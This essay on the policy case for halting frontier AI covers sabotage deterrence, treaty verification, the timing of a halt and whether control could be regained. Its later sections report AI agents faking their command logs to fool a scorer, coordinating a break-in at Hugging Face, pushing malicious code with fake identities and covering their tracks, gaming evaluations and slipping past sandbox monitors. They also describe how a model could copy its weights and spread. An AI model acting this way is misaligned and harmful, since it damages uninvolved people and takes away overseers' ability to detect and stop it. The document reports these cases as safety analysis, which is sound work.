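**Deterrence by sabotage.** Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate or destroy it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, first through covert interference in training runs, then through open cyberattacks, and finally through physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their main example of a red line is a large number of AI systems doing AI research without people.

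MAIM could help enforce a treaty, though it doesn't need one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. They think states can already do both, because frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, the chip supply chain is fragile, and most AI companies have lax security.

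Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Under a halt, slowing a project might be enough. Sabotage that halved a hidden site's output would turn 29 days into 58, giving inspectors and diplomats another month.

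Michael Mazarr, a defense expert at the RAND Corporation, considers the threat unconvincing. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly warns that a capability gap of several months might look so decisive that the country behind attacks the other's AI infrastructure.

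Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

This answer to vagueness is reasonable, but it does not deal with false alarms. Suppose agencies investigate 1,000 suspicious buildings, one of which houses a secret AI project. Their test detects a real project 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent buildings. They should expect about ten false alarms, so any one alarm has only about an 8 percent chance of being right. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags the building, the chance rises to about 89 percent. But there may not be time for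 a second test in a 10-day breakout.

A treaty can reduce the risk of misreading by drawing the red line at something easier to observe. *Refining MAIM* recommends drawing it at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, well before anyone has automated AI research. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an undeclared cluster is a violation, so nobody has to judge how close its owner is to superintelligence. The draft also provides for surprise inspections within 24 hours, which could settle many false alarms before a government considered an attack.

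Protecting data centers has mixed effects. Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs and make their own facilities resilient by hiding, dispersing and defending them. That could make a first strike less tempting, but hidden and dispersed chips are what inspectors would be looking for under a halt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat.

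**The case for force.** If a country is determined to build superintelligence despite international pressure, Yudkowsky and Soares want the treaty's members to be ready to attack it, even if it responds with war. The members would announce this clearly in advance to avoid miscalculation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a leader who did not believe in the danger would hesitate if the United States, China, Russia and other powers all said they would treat such a project as a threat to their survival. MIRI applies the same principle to inspections. Under what it calls "verification at gunpoint", a government that cannot prove its innocence must expect the others to destroy its AI infrastructure.

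If one accepts that a project is likely to kill everyone, limited military action against it is hard to rule out. But the precedents cited for such action involve countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, are both nuclear powers, so force is a much more plausible way to make a small country comply than to enforce a treaty between those two.

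### Countries that never join

MIRI lists several ways countries outside the agreement could cause trouble, even without building superintelligence. Researchers could move there, member countries could run secret projects there, and their companies could undercut competitors that have to pay for inspections.

The draft treaty is meant to make staying out unattractive. Members would share access to monitored computing and help poorer countries with the cost of joining. Outsiders would get no new chips or chipmaking equipment, and their AI services might be banned from members' markets. The draft's ban on research would also apply to members' citizens abroad, and members could arrest those who broke it.

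If the coalition included the United States, China and their close partners, outsiders would have great difficulty making frontier chips, and the ones they already had would gradually wear out. Research is harder to contain. MIRI cites early work finding that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test, so a country could keep improving its methods without a large data center. But MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way.

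A reader of MIRI's reply about cheating asked how anyone would stop a drug cartel, which has money, smuggling routes and little fear of governments. The answer was that members would crack down on chip smuggling and recruitment, much as they would if the cartel were seeking other weapons of mass destruction. Monitored chips would still have legal uses, so there would be no large surplus for criminals to buy. A cartel also has fewer experts than a state and no nuclear weapons, so it is probably a less serious threat than a hostile government.

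Countries outside the agreement also complicate the rules for leaving it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines one that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data center. The fastest frontier site so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends letting members leave with four months' notice so they can stay ahead. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of large clusters. A short notice period protects members from an outsider, but it also gives a member a lawful route to breakout. A country with 100,000 chips could leave after four months and finish the run in the example 29 days later.

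### Leaks and loopholes

A violator needs much less computing if it steals a finished model. If the stolen weights saved nine-tenths of the work in the example, the 10,000-chip site would need 29 days instead of 290. Better security at AI companies would make theft harder, but it would also cut off some of the information that foreign governments get by spying on rivals. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing rivals is already harder than advocates of MAIM acknowledge. Inspectors with agreed access could keep other governments informed even if companies locked out spies.

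Anyone can download a model that its developer publishes, without having to steal it. Downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, and Axios reported in July that they were closing the gap. If a halt covered only the leading developers, anyone might eventually be able to download a model as good as theirs. A halt that began very close to the capability threshold would therefore have to stop the release of downloadable models too.

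The draft treaty's exceptions can also grow. It allows some large training runs for medicine and self-driving cars, and companies would have good reason to describe general research as one of these uses. Small increases in the computation limit would add up too. If the limit rose by 25 percent every three months while better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, the most capable legal training run would become about seven times as effective each year. A thousandfold safety margin would then last about three and a half years, compared with more than six under a fixed limit.

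Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would end the restrictions, whether or not the danger had passed. A fixed end date would be easy to verify but would let developers prepare for a burst of activity as it approached. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, with a new organization set up at the start of that period to specify when AI development can safely continue. Companies could still lobby this organization, but it could base its conditions on what researchers had learned since the treaty began.

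Even good monitoring would not settle these disputes. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspectors who can show a country has broken a rule still cannot give it a reason to keep accepting that rule as its leaders and relative power change.

### The jump when a halt ends

Chips that accumulate during a halt would be ready for use when it ended. Tom Davidson calls them "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan, which holds back software progress but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed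 in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Unused research would add to the jump. Under Plan A, companies publish new methods even when the authorities judge them too dangerous to use, so a government that broke the agreement could adopt years of banned improvements at once. More countries would also have enough computing to attempt it. A faster intelligence explosion makes little difference if uncontrolled development would almost certainly be fatal anyway, but if the risk would otherwise have been 10 percent, a failed halt could make the world considerably less safe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that an ineffective pause can backfire in this way, but still considers a simple slowdown probably better than none.

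Plan A's remedy is to destroy the extra computing if the deal breaks down. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the two countries would hold kill switches for each other's new chips. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese data centers would be in Canada, within America's reach. The chips in these data centers would stop working without regular encrypted permission from the other country.

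Davidson doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centers. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, the United States would destroy China's in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A Chinese government unsure of the danger might hesitate for days, long enough for the intelligence explosion to finish. Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically, without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone checked it.

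The alternative is to stop the growth of computing as well. In Gan's model, the breakout time shrinks during a halt only because computing grows, so a fixed stock of chips would keep it constant and also limit the jump at the end. The draft treaty does this only partly, since it restricts better chip designs but would let monitored factories continue to produce chips. Davidson, who wants slow progress rather than a complete halt, would also begin by limiting computing, because governments could easily allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones.

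## Whether to stop early or late

Halting early gives up some of the benefits of better AI and the chance to learn from stronger models. A late halt may come after someone has already crossed the capability threshold without noticing. Grace thinks halting late is the far worse mistake, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little, since a badly designed rule will often do no more than slow AI down by accident. This argument is convincing if people can end a halt once they realize it came too soon, but less so to someone who expects a halt to become permanent.

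### The case for waiting

Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A lasting halt at the level of GPT-4 would have left researchers without this evidence. But this argument doesn't show when to stop, because researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, and so on up to the first model that nobody can control.

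More capable AI could also do much of the safety research, so a halt that began too early would leave people without AI systems good enough for this work. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports restraint but disagrees with people who want safety researchers to work on almost nothing else. He thinks it is well worth trying to make automated alignment researchers safe, even for someone who expects alignment to be difficult.

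In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models what extra safety research could achieve without a halt. In the model, a company moves computation from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results give some support for continuing development while devoting much more computation to safety. But a 51 percent chance of catastrophe is still terrible, and the model assumes that more computation for safety research reliably makes later models less dangerous.

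Political support for a halt may be hard to win twice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. Ignored warnings could also weaken support if no catastrophe follows. Recent history is somewhat reassuring. The leading laboratories ignored the 2023 call for a pause and no catastrophe followed, but three years later more than a thousand of their employees asked for the tools to slow down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but expects the speed of progress to frighten people sooner or later. If so, there will probably be more than one opportunity to win support for a halt.

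A company could also keep the losses from an early pause small enough that it could try more than once. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Irving doubts that companies would carry out a conditional plan such as Alexander's, in which careful companies stop together at the last possible moment. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, which companies seldom do.

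### The case for stopping early

In Häggström's analogy, a driver near the Grand Canyon has to stop because fog hides the edge, so there is no moment when braking is obviously necessary. Westover (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the AI Futures Project's blog. Westover adds that even a driver who can see the cliff should brake well before it, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

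Both warnings apply to AI, although the comparison with driving is imperfect. A company that stops can still be harmed by what its competitors build, unlike a driver, who is safe after stopping. Researchers also learn from stronger models, whereas a driver learns nothing by going closer to the danger. Rough numbers show how much the two warnings matter.

Once the American and Chinese governments both want a verified halt, they would probably need one to two years to put it into force. In 18 months, AI's research ability would grow eightfold if it doubled every six months, or 64-fold if it doubled every three. Governments that want to stop just short of the threshold would therefore have to decide, or at least prepare, while AI still looks far from dangerous.

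Suppose someone will cross the threshold between six months and four years from now, with every date in that period equally likely. A halt that takes effect after 18 months has a 29 percent chance of being too late, and each further month of delay adds about 2.4 percentage points. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if what researchers learn in that time outweighs the added risk.

Outsiders may also underestimate how close the edge is, because companies hold stronger models than they release. METR could see the recent acceleration at Anthropic because it had access to unreleased models. British government testers have identified the newest model in one set of tests only by a code name, DERWENT, and have not said who made it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The companies can't be sure of seeing the edge either, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)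 lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Whether tests could give the signal

If tests could show when a model was becoming dangerous, a government could wait for that signal before stopping development. But it is easier to test for dangerous abilities than to test whether a model will misuse them, especially if the model can tell a test from real work.

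The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published new test results on December 2. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, though a model may consider the possibility of a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and found that this awareness influenced a concrete choice in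 43 percent of the audits, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much better or worse the model would have behaved without this awareness.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what the model has noticed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

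Suppose a rule depends on test results, and a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Safe models always pass the test, and dangerous ones fail it 90 percent of the time unless they notice they are being tested and behave well for that reason.

| How often a dangerous model notices and behaves well | Chance that it passes | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 2% |
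| Half the time | 55% | 12% |
| 96% of the time | 96% | 19% |

In the last row, the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass. That row is a worst case, because AISI's figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it changed its behavior. But nobody can say which row describes a real model. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the scenario of a July security incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested.

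A failed test is informative even when the model seems to think that nothing in it is real. In one incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in such tests as important evidence.

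Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings. Evaluators could then look for awareness a model does not express, or suppress that awareness and see what the model does. This would make tests more useful, but it requires much more cooperation from companies than ordinary testing.

Regulators could also monitor models for misbehavior while they run, but this is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. In a simulated sandbox with weak defenses, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs,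 so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning, and it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### What should trigger a slowdown

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Under what Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors before deploying a model that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it fails, it must halt development until it has addressed the auditors' concerns. Amodei similarly proposes blocking models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities.

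Westover thinks such a rule would act too late and miss some dangers. A company with poor security could discover a better algorithm and have it stolen without ever building a dangerous model. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make controversial judgments under great pressure to let AI progress continue, and companies might keep taking the same risks with official approval.

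*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* considers a target of 0.25 percent existential risk and points out that an 80 percent chance of safety may be much easier to reach than real confidence. To get from a 20 percent chance of danger to 0.25 percent, a company would need evidence about 100 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The test in the example provides a factor of ten if models never notice it, so two independent tests of that quality would be enough. But a dangerous model that can recognize tests will probably pass both for the same reason.

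The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable, regardless of test results. Auditors would then have to measure how a company used its chips, which is easier than judging whether a model was trustworthy. But a cap slows safe work as well as dangerous work, and nobody can derive the right level from evidence.

Supporters of a conditional rule don't want to slow AI development before it poses a serious danger. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes an "if-then" version in which policymakers identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move resources to serving customers, making models safer or improving society's resilience.

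The AI Futures Project would ideally regulate risk directly too, since companies with a strong safety case could then proceed, giving people more time to use capable AI for safety research. But it prefers simpler limits because risk estimates are subjective. That is a good reason to use tests only to add restrictions for now. A cap could apply by default, and a failed test could tighten it or stop a project, but a pass alone would not lift it. Regulators could give passes more weight as they learned how models behave when they don't suspect a test.

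Either kind of rule needs reliable information about what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any restriction, including a delay before it uses a new model internally, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland therefore wants companies to report how they divide their computation, with auditors checking the reports. Governments could start with these audited reports before they settle the dispute about triggers.

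### Bostrom's model of the best time

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The analysis counts only the interests of people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, but if superintelligence cured aging, Bostrom estimates that they could expect about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, people would live longer on average with a launch as long as:

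(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. But people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p*₀ be the initial risk and *g* the fraction by which it falls each year, so that it declines at a continuous rate of *s* = −ln(1 − *g*). Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the longest lives on average is:

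*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
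| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and safety research progresses fairly slowly. If the research moves quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly moves, waiting rarely achieves enough to justify the deaths in the meantime.

Superintelligence would still be dangerous after these delays. By the same formula, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *s*). If safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, people would launch when there is still about a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

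The answer depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, and a better quality of life after superintelligence shortens it.

Leaving out future generations matters even more. Suppose the only aim were human survival, and other dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. With an initial risk from AI of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay would be about 38 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom recognizes that this wider view could change the conclusion and leaves it for later work.

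A more detailed version of the model separates the time before the technology exists from a deliberate pause just before its full use. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive in the first weeks or months after a system is ready, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems. In many of the cases, the best plan is to reach this stage quickly ("swift to harbor") and then pause ("slow to berth") for some months or a few years.

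For this plan to work, a company would have to build a nearly superintelligent system without launching it, and keep it contained while researchers studied it and used it for their work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, before anyone had decided to let them act outside it. A pause before launch would come too late if a system could do catastrophic damage during testing.

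Bostrom also models a policy that responds to tests. At first, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, averaging 50 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one pass lowers the average to about 20 percent and a second lowers it to about 12. This policy is better than a fixed date because it allows an early launch after good results and a longer wait after bad ones. But it assumes that dangerous systems do not pass by recognizing the test.

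Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### How long a halt must last

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

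They partly aim at different targets. The time needed to reduce a risk from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is ln(*p*₀/*p*₁) ÷ *s*, where *s* is again the speed of safety research. The table assumes a starting risk of 20 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk after two years | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 28 years | 50 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |

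In the middle row, Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because two years would remove three-quarters of the danger but still leave a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. In the top row, two years would achieve very little, and a halt would have to last for decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and the rate may vary. If Bostrom is right that the easiest progress comes first, the first year or two of a late halt would be the most valuable, which supports Amodei. But the remaining risk would be slow to remove, so a government that insisted on a very low risk would have to wait longer than the table suggests. If alignment depends on a discovery that nobody has made, the risk might hardly change for years and then drop suddenly, so a fixed end date would make little sense.

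A halt without a fixed end date could also last too long. Bostrom compares decision-makers to a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. On each planned launch date, the danger would be immediate and most of the benefits distant, so they might keep postponing the launch. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most circumstances, but he is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The council in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be such a body. It would have no end date, and each member could veto any decision to loosen the rules.

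## What follows if AI systems gain control, and whether people could take it back

After a technological disaster, investigators usually find the cause, governments tighten the rules, and engineers build a safer reactor or aircraft. Advocates of a halt doubt that this would work after a loss of control to AI systems, because the people who should correct the mistake would have lost the power to do so.

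Gruetzemacher (2026), who writes about what to do once an AI system operates outside human control, uses a definition of loss of control that depends on whether people can regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control as a matter of degree. An agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon is a minor case, but the loss of control that could justify a worldwide halt is one that nobody can reverse.

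### Why stepping in afterwards might fail

An AI system that can carry out a long operation without help, as present systems can, could finish it before people had decided how to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the 10th, ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the 11th and had administrator-level access to several groups of servers on the 12th, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th and connected it to the break-in a day later.

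MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Automatic monitors can react faster than people. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns. Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. But the more people rely on AI for monitoring, the more their control depends on that AI being trustworthy.

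Shutting down one data center would achieve little if copies of the system were running elsewhere. To spread, a system would have to steal its own weights, find computers powerful enough to run them and keep those computers online. The transfer could be quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in a little over two hours. Finding somewhere to run it is harder. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy would need at least 13 of them.

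If investigators had a 95 percent chance of finding any given copy of an AI system, they would find all of ten copies about 60 percent of the time, but all of a hundred copies less than 1 percent of the time. Current systems have only some of the abilities they would need to spread this way. OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but that is much easier than running a copy of a frontier model there. Anthropic examined three break-ins by its own models and found that none had copied itself out (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

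A government might also hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals, banks or power companies relied on. This could happen with any system useful enough that people stopped maintaining an alternative, even if the system wasn't cunning. Dependence on any single model still seems limited. The US government evidently thought customers could manage without two of Anthropic's models when it briefly banned them in June. But competing models remained available, and the same order could be much more disruptive once infrastructure operators have built AI into their core functions.

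A system would be hardest to stop if it expected people to intervene and prepared for that. It might behave well until it was strong enough to overcome their intervention. It would need to understand how people monitored it, deceive them for a long time and have a goal that outlasted its current task. Today's systems can do the first two in a crude way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents learned to make their records show one command while the computer ran another. METR found altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined.

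The alterations METR saw were small tests, meant to fool an automatic scorer, not people. The agents also described their plans openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, but none of the 2026 incidents revealed a lasting plan to escape human control.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The incident began with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it succeeded. OpenAI was testing its models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that some tasks were impossible.

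OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But they could install software from a shared internal store, and on July 8 one agent used the store to leave messages for the others. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others.

The agents had soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. After reading a paper about the test, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for a way to deceive it. About 700 of them joined the attack to look for data on Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

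Agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most joined because they thought it would help their peers. OpenAI quotes one agent that hesitated until another posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorization. A few refused to take part.

People regained control in stages. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. By then many of the runs had ended, for reasons METR could not determine. Other agents spent the next six days breaking further into OpenAI's own network, until a security alert on July 19 led staff to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the main model involved. It says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

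METR's account is unusually detailed for an outside investigation, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they did not investigate what happened after July 13. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

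### The incidents at Anthropic and in Britain

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, which revealed three incidents. It later found a fourth, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. Its task was again to retrieve a flag.

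Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials, reached a database and continued after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying the target as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

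Anthropic at first considered the three incidents it had found closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It changed its mind after replaying parts of them with altered evidence. Mythos 5 usually kept attacking when the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no coordination between agents, no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation.

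The British incident happened during tests by UK AISI, which had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their cybersecurity filters. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

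AISI later tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary Mythos 5 was using to track its work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, the model still attacked in every trial. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The trials used a simulated internet, so these attacks harmed nobody.

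The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, compared with 8 percent or less for each of the other six models. GPT-5.5 never did, but its stated reasons for stopping were mainly practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The newest Anthropic models seldom or never attacked, though they suspected more often that they were in an alignment test.

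The table shows how each incident ended.

| Incident | What stopped the activity | When the operator found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI later stopped the runs | 11 days after the agents began exchanging messages on July 8 |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | PyPI automatically removed the package after about an hour | In a review on July 24 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | The test runs ended | In the same review |
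| Anthropic's research model | The model stopped itself | In the same review |
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 | The test run ended | In August, about seven months later |
| AISI's test | A maintainer refused the code, and staff stopped the runs | Within three days of the first unauthorized action |

Opponents of a halt can point out that people regained control in all of these events, and that ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the trouble. The programmer Simon Willison emphasized the testers' role, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off (Willison, 2026). Supporters of a halt can reply that nobody told OpenAI's agents to organize, and that Anthropic learned of its incidents only by searching old records. AISI itself says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on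 human vigilance.

People regained control because, as far as the investigators could tell, the models ran on computers that the companies or testers could switch off, and none tried to keep running somewhere else. The operators could therefore respond late and still succeed. This is good evidence that people can stop systems that don't resist being switched off, but little evidence about whether they could stop more capable systems that do.

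### Preparing to regain control

If an AI system escaped onto other people's computers, many companies and governments would have to act together to respond. Gruetzemacher notes that much research covers how to prevent a loss of control, but very little covers what to do after one. Gruetzemacher's framework divides the work into response, which means containing the system and neutralizing the threat, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an escape does less damage.

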